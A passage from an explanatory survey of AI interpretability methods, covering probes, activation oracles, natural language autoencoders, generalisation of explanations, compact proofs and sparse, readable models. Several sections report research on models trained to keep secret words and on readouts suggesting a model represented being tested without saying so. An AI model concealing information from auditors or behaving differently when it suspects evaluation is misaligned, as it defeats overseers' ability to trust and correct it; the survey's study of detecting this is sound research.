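The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must sometimes fall outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour in that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Attributions work well for linear models, which don't meet it.

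This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output depended on that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

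Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. If the loan applicant above lost the high income and kept the savings, the score would fall by 4, not by the Shapley value of 3. Shapley values are still a reasonable way to divide up a total, but not to predict the effect of changing an input. Saliency maps that pass the randomisation tests can suggest what to check. If a map highlights the metal token on an X-ray, researchers can cover the token and see whether the diagnosis changes.

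### Reading a property from the activations

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. Researchers train the probe's weights on labelled examples without changing the network.

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, as the XOR network with a spare neuron shows. The spare neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), but its outgoing weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output. A probe can still tell from this neuron whether both inputs are 1, because its activation reaches 2 only then. Without the spare neuron, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations, so no probe could tell them apart. To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output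 changes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they subtracted the direction for "being tested".

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it throughout the text, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. They train the same kind of probe on these labels and calculate

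selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that memorises a label for each word does well on both tasks, so it has low selectivity. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94 percent on parts of speech and 74 percent on the control task. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a control score depends only on the probe. Activations usually identify the word, so they can also help a probe predict random labels.

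The control also has to account for the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning recover the answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. All 50 probes still beat a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position.

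### Salmon and random networks

Probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible findings in random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability therefore has a problem similar to that of a 2009 brain-scanning study. Neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 positive results.

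Its remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If there are B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Researchers don't have to train the random networks, so the test often takes little compute.

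The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using 100 random versions of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In another small language model, Pythia-160m, probes predicted the location of places from their names. Probes on the word representations at the model's input already had an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

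A probe that fails this test may still correctly show that the activations contain information such as a review's sentiment, because even a random network can pass on much of what its input contains. Comparing the trained network with a random one measures how much information the training added, which is usually what researchers want to make claims about.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to report how much a finding varies with the data, the random seed and the choice of method, and to list all the explanations that fit equally well. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, so each looks like a complete explanation by itself. Researchers should then report that either neuron is enough. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out an explanation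 based on B alone, because the output becomes 1. A comparison with random networks would not have revealed this.

### Training a model to describe activations

A probe can only answer the question that researchers trained it on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the oracle's own activation h becomes

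h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the activation under study, rescaled to the length of h. The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about instructions in the other model's prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that examines a model's internals. On three of the four, they also matched or beat methods that only question the model.

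However, a fluent answer may come from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the activations it reads. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) found that on a common set of factual questions, a model that read only the original text did as well as earlier verbalisers that read the activations. The researchers then taught a model facts about fictional people. One verbaliser named a person's country correctly 72 percent of the time when the country fitted the person's name, 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the facts, and never when the names and facts were made up.

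Li and colleagues got a worse result from the reverse test, in which they taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the model under study. The verbaliser named the right favourite food 45 percent of the time, so it was presenting facts from its own training as if they came from the other model. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did recover biographical facts that only the model under study had learned, so broader training seems to help. But training on the wrong examples can do harm. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained further on activations from secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

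### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Oracles need examples with known answers, which limits what they can learn. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid this need by training two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Both first learn from summaries that Claude wrote. The verbaliser then gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

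Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to recover an activation and still describe it wrongly. If the verbaliser always wrote "Paris" for London and "London" for Paris, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the reconstruction would be just as good. The initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style make such a code less likely, but the reconstruction score can't rule it out.

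Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which reduced the score only slightly. This is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a code that consistently swaps one meaning for another would survive translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) replaces the reconstructor with one trained separately, which is a better check for hidden codes. It also compares reconstructions with mismatched activations and uses fresh probes to check what the activations contain.

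Many of the individual claims are unreliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model used each description to answer questions about the original text and to pick that text's true continuation from ten candidates. A separate check compared every claim with the original text.

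| Model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One description was right that the text was about the real name of a man who used a stage name, but it gave three different names, all wrong. The last column may overstate the problem, because it also counts true claims about what the model is about to write as unsupported if they aren't in the text. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. They advise reading descriptions for themes, and trusting a detail more if it recurs across neighbouring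 tokens.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", researchers took a verbal description of its activations, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and edited related details to match. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house". This shows that the edited direction affects the rhyme, but it doesn't show that every sentence in the description is true.

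The same caution applies to descriptions of what a model believes. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5 percent of Opus 4.6's transcripts. On seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

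If researchers already know what they are looking for, a probe is usually the better choice. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. Probes also need far less compute, since an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

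Verbal readouts are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The readouts repeatedly referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

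## Does knowing a model's mechanism predict its behaviour on new inputs?

Many researchers study the inside of a model hoping to predict what it will do on untested inputs. If we know which computation produces the outputs, we can work through it for a new input to find the model's output. For example, the two XOR networks from earlier agree on all four training inputs, but we can tell from their formulas alone that one will output 2 and the other 0 for the input (2, 0).

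In that example the explanation covers the whole network. Explanations of larger networks leave most of the network out, so using one to predict behaviour on new inputs requires three premises: the explanation is faithful, the mechanism it describes keeps operating on those inputs, and nothing it leaves out can determine the output instead.

Suppose the first XOR network had an extra neuron, max(0, x₁ − 1), with an outgoing weight of 5. The neuron outputs 0 on all four training inputs, so switching it off there changes nothing, and an explanation that leaves it out would pass every test on those inputs. On the input (2, 0), that explanation predicts 2, but the network outputs 7.

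### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often simplify a model's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers then simplified the activations that determine where the model attends.

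The simplified network, which kept only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Someone who used the simplified version to predict the original's behaviour would therefore have expected errors that the original didn't make.

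Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket, was wrong in the opposite way. It matched the original model on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75 percent right.

The low-dimensional version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer differences. Knowing whether a depth is odd or even is enough to tell 2 from 3, but not 3 from 5. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a similar example. A network still identified an easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only two principal components, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

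Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger code-completion models, which they trained on Java. They simplified one attention head at a time. One head seemed to help the model repeat names from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model's predictions of repeated names matched the original's 75 percent of the time on Java, but as little as 61 percent on other programming languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and not clear for Java code with deeper nesting. How well a simplification works on new inputs therefore depends on how precise the information has to be, which is hard to know before testing.

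### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Researchers can also check whether a known mechanism is operating on a particular new input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct.

In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Solving it requires working out whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers located such intermediate results in the activations, then copied them from a new question into questions the model had already answered correctly.

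Suppose the new item costs $9 and the upper bound is $7, so the price is not below the upper bound. Copying that result into a question about a $5 item with bounds of $2 and $8 should change the answer from yes to no. If copying usually has the expected effect, the method predicts that the model answered the new question correctly. Otherwise, the model probably didn't compute the result in its usual way, and the method predicts an error.

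Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks. They made two changes to each task that lowered the model's accuracy without changing how to solve the task. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows one change per task and the best version of each method.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Copying test |
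|---|---|---|---|
| Price between bounds, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The copying test did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. It helped less on the exam, which mixes subjects such as law and algebra, because the researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond the multiple-choice format. On unchanged exam questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor.

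These results are good evidence that knowing a model's mechanism can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But the method has to run the model on each new input before it can make a prediction, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify in advance which kinds of question the model is likely to get wrong. It also needs people who can describe at least part of the solution.

Causal influence alone did not make an activation a good predictor either. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

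In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) turned a harder version of this problem into a public competition. Each entry receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as new variable names, irrelevant information or typing errors. It must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models. They keep 30 problems secret for the final test.

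Strong models can become less accurate when a problem's text changes. On one triangle problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent after rephrasing. On another problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60 to 30 percent. The organisers picked these cases as examples, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

Before the competition opened, the organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. A probe predicted robustness correctly 58 percent of the time, plus or minus about 8 points. A classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was correct 69 percent of the time, plus or minus about 10 points. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time, so the probe's advantage over guessing is not convincing. The final leaderboard was scheduled for 1 December 2026.

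The rules allow entries to use token probabilities and other outputs as well as activations. A high score would therefore show that robustness is predictable, but not that understanding the mechanism helped. Showing that it helped would require an entry based on the mechanism to beat the ones based on confidence.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how networks would treat a class of new inputs by looking only at how they processed familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. The training strings were either properly nested, such as (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify them all either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

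The two rules give different answers for the string `())(`. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the second closing bracket has nothing to close. All the networks scored at least 99 percent on familiar strings, but their results on strings like this one differed greatly from one network to another.

Eighteen of the single-layer networks followed neither rule and instead accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have done this on familiar strings, because they would have wrongly accepted half of those they had to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the behaviour comes from a circuit that formed early in training, which the networks later learned to suppress only on familiar strings. If so, these networks are a real example of the problem with the extra XOR neuron.

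The researchers then looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened so far from all other positions. They expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the badly ordered strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

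On networks held out from the analysis, predictions based on the attention heads had an AUC of 0.85. A predictor that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers and the amount of weight decay, did better, at 0.95. But when the held-out networks had a new combination of settings, its AUC fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while the predictions based on attention heads still had an AUC of 0.73. Examining the attention heads was therefore useful mainly when there were no similar networks with known behaviour. That is probably the more realistic situation, though an AUC of 0.73 is far from reliable.

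Li and colleagues ablated these heads by replacing their learned attention with equal attention to all earlier positions. In networks with one type of head, this weakened the nesting rule, as we would expect if the heads helped to carry it out. Surprisingly, networks with the other, much more common type followed the rule more closely after the ablation. The presence of this more common type was a good predictor that a network followed the rule, even though the heads worked against it.

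The same ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested the attention heads only on familiar strings would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model should move "does" to the front, but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't". Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to move the right verb (AUC 0.76), but removing these heads had almost no effect.

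An explanation can therefore predict behaviour without being faithful. But such predictions rely on a correlation across many networks. The developers of a large commercial model have only a few comparable models, so they could not easily check whether a similar sign is reliable.

### How far the evidence reaches

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Observations can show that two things occur together, while interventions can show that changing one changes the other. Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

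Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Even if changing certain activations changes how often the model refuses the prompts in a test, this doesn't show that those activations are its only mechanism for refusing, or that the same change would stop a new kind of jailbreak.

The evidence about a model's mechanism usually fits several explanations. For example, if the sentiment and the topic of the texts always change together, no analysis of those texts can separate the model's representation of one from the other. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine translation, where a model's internals may represent a person's gender directly or only use the person's profession as a stand-in. Repeating the analysis can support both explanations every time, so researchers have to find unfamiliar inputs for which the two predict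 different translations. In such cases, researchers need tests on new inputs to establish the explanation, so the explanation can't fully replace those tests.

Li and colleagues' results fit this argument better than they first seem to. Observations are the right evidence that networks with a certain head usually follow the nesting rule, because that claim is about a correlation. The claim that the head carries out the rule has to be tested by intervening on the head, and for most of these heads the intervention contradicted it. But the results also show that intervening only on familiar inputs isn't enough.

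Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims mostly can't be verified without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for simple edits, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is much harder to know that the edit changed only the intended concept.

### Proving how a network behaves

A mathematical proof can cover inputs nobody has tested, and it has to account for the parts of the network the explanation leaves out. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but this is rarely feasible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that understanding a network's mechanism can make a proof of its accuracy much shorter.

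Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so a number 5 below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention as the largest.

Because of the architecture, a proof that a network is right about an input only needs to check related sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The mechanism reduces the checking further, because numbers well below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them all together and check only the worst case. The table gives averages for all 151 networks.

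| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simpler approximations | 61.0% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee gets weaker. For example, the table of numbers that controls attention is almost entirely a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest is small but not zero, and because nobody knows how such remainders combine, the proof has to allow for the worst combination.

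Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 3 points, and 20 unexplained parts can each change that lead by up to 0.2. If each part raises or lowers the lead at random, together they usually change it by about 0.9, and the answer stays right. But they could all lower the lead, by 4 points in total, so the proof has to count this input as a possible error.

Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. The tightness of the guarantee can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this measure to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two permutations, such as reorderings of five objects. Two earlier groups had explained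 the networks with different algorithms, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. The paper's more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, and the calculation was three times faster than running every input. The guarantees were weaker for the other networks, perhaps because the explanation still misses something in them.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to layers of ReLU neurons. Running every input through such a layer takes computation proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The goal was to make it proportional to their sum instead. For 10,000 inputs and 50,000 weights, the product is 500 million and the sum is 60,000. Wu and colleagues report that the study achieved bounds that need only this smaller amount of computation, by treating the neurons as an approximate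 way to calculate an integral.

All these proofs cover tasks whose possible inputs and correct outputs are exactly defined. Nobody can write down such a definition for the X-rays a new hospital might produce. People also had to write the proofs by hand for each task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid writing proofs by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error in this description from layer to layer:

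error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is 0.03 after two layers and 10.23 after ten. In tests on a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single block of neurons but not for the whole model.

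Part of the new error arises because several features can act on the same neuron, and the proof includes only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of the features' combined effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60 percent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Stronger penalties raised it to 92 percent but also increased reconstruction error by a quarter.

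## Can networks be trained to be easier to understand?

Circuits, probes and proofs all deal with a network after training. Another approach is to restrict the model before training so that people can read the result. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models of this kind in areas like criminal justice and healthcare, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

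### Rules instead of explanations

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, mainly objects to explaining an opaque model with a second model that imitates it. If the imitation agreed with the original on every input, we could use it instead. If it agrees on only 90 percent of inputs, it misdescribes the original on the other 10 percent. Even where the outputs match, the two models may use different information. A model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history may appear to use race, because race is correlated with both. This objection has less force against circuits, which researchers test by changing the original network.

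Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error.

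The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, though. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

A program found the three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the cases. The program searches the possible lists directly instead of using gradient descent, and mathematical shortcuts let it find the best one in under a minute.

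### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team find errors in the data, and correcting them brought larger gains.

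*On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, a 2026 AIhub interview, attributes the finding that simple models can match complex ones to noise. Noisy data make it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models do about equally well, and some of them are usually simple. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, which trained models 68,500 times on 20 tabular datasets, also found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

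But opaque models lead the current rankings. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets that rates models with the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of beating the other model. In the October 2026 rankings in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), a pretrained network called TabFM came first with 1,883 points. The best linear model had 1,033, so the odds of TabFM beating it were about 130 to 1.

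Elo counts wins but not margins, so a tiny advantage on every dataset would give the same ranking as a large one. The list also leaves out the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which is much more flexible than the readable models it includes. Someone who needs the highest possible accuracy has a reason to choose an opaque model, but we can't tell from the ranking how much accuracy they would gain. The benchmark also excludes distribution shifts, so it can't show which models perform better on unfamiliar data.

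An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model. Its basic form learns a curve for each input and adds up their values, and people can inspect each curve separately. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends on several others. The basic form can't compute XOR, for example. The outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) use the same four curve values as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two pairs must have the same total, but XOR requires the first pair to total 0 and the second to total 2.

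Adding functions of two inputs solves this problem, but these functions can be very irregular. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that people can plot them but often can't make sense of them or check them against what they know. BAM allows only smooth hills and valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. In one example, three such functions predict whether a passenger survived the Titanic. For one passenger, the total was −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, which corresponds to a 13 percent chance of survival.

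On a dataset about bicycle rentals, where the inputs interact strongly, the errors were:

| Model | What a person has to inspect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One weight per input | 141.9 |
| EBM, single inputs only | One curve per input | 99.8 |
| BAM | 15 smooth hills or valleys | 66.0 |
| EBM with pairs of inputs | Curves and irregular surfaces | 49.4 |

On the other five datasets, BAM was roughly as accurate as additive models with single inputs. Koike trained it by back-propagation, restarting ten times because the result depended on the starting values. So gradient descent produces a model people can read if the architecture can represent only a few simple functions.

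This is much harder for images and language, where a single pixel or token means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far more accurate in computer vision, but thinks researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She told AIhub that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them.

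### Networks of curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, are like additive models stacked in layers. Each connection has a learned curve instead of a weight, and each neuron only adds up its inputs. Two layers are enough to multiply x by y:

A = x + y, B = x² + y², output = ½A² − ½B

For the inputs 3 and 4, A is 7, B is 25 and the output is 12. A person who plotted the six curves could recognise the formula.

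Later tests were less encouraging. Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared these networks in 2024 with ordinary ones that had the same number of parameters or used the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, audio and text, while the new ones were ahead only at fitting symbolic formulas. That advantage seemed to come from the type of curve, because ordinary networks did about as well with the same type. Søgaard's point about size also applies here, so readable curves help only if there are few of them.

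### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead restricted the connections between neurons. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron in these models has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary, or dense, network, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Having so few connections makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

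After each ordinary update, the training procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. With a limit of two, for example, the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −1.1 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.1. All four weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return from zero if an update makes it large enough. The limit falls during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

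To isolate circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. They gave every node (a neuron, or a channel that a layer reads or writes) a switch that, when off, fixes the node at its average activation. They then kept the model's weights fixed and trained the switches to minimise the error on one task plus the size of the circuit.

One task is to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

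1. The opening mark activates one channel if it is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. The first neuron makes a later attention head attend to the opening mark, and the head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
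4. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The circuit can do the task with the rest of the model switched off, and the model fails without it. But the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections its main components have to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so this explanation doesn't cover everything they do.

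Another circuit let the researchers predict errors on new inputs. The model must close a list with two brackets if it is inside another list, and with one if it is not. The circuit determines which by averaging the signal from opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.25 over 8 tokens but only 0.025 over 80. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

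The three circuits they studied closely took about a day of work each, and the researchers had picked tasks that looked simple.

### Smaller circuits, weaker models

Across the 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but made it less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and the model more capable, probably because the nonzero weights could then be placed among more possible connections.

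Gradient descent trained both the sparse and the dense models, so much of what makes dense models hard to understand must come from letting every neuron connect to every other. Cammarata's changes to InceptionV1 also suggest that architecture matters a lot. But the sparse models are less capable, which suggests that many of the extra connections are useful.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the best models, and they found it hard to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge a year later. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of nonzero weights. Most of the model's neurons have a single meaning, and moderately wider layers can make up for the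 lost accuracy.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If bridges worked at scale, developers could keep their dense models and use sparse ones to study them.

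### Do the pruned circuits describe the model?

Pruning looks for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers, but the full model may get them in another way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on small models trained on children's stories. As before, sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was less clear on one of the three tasks.

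Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "she" or "he". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the pruning had built a circuit for it from parts with other functions.

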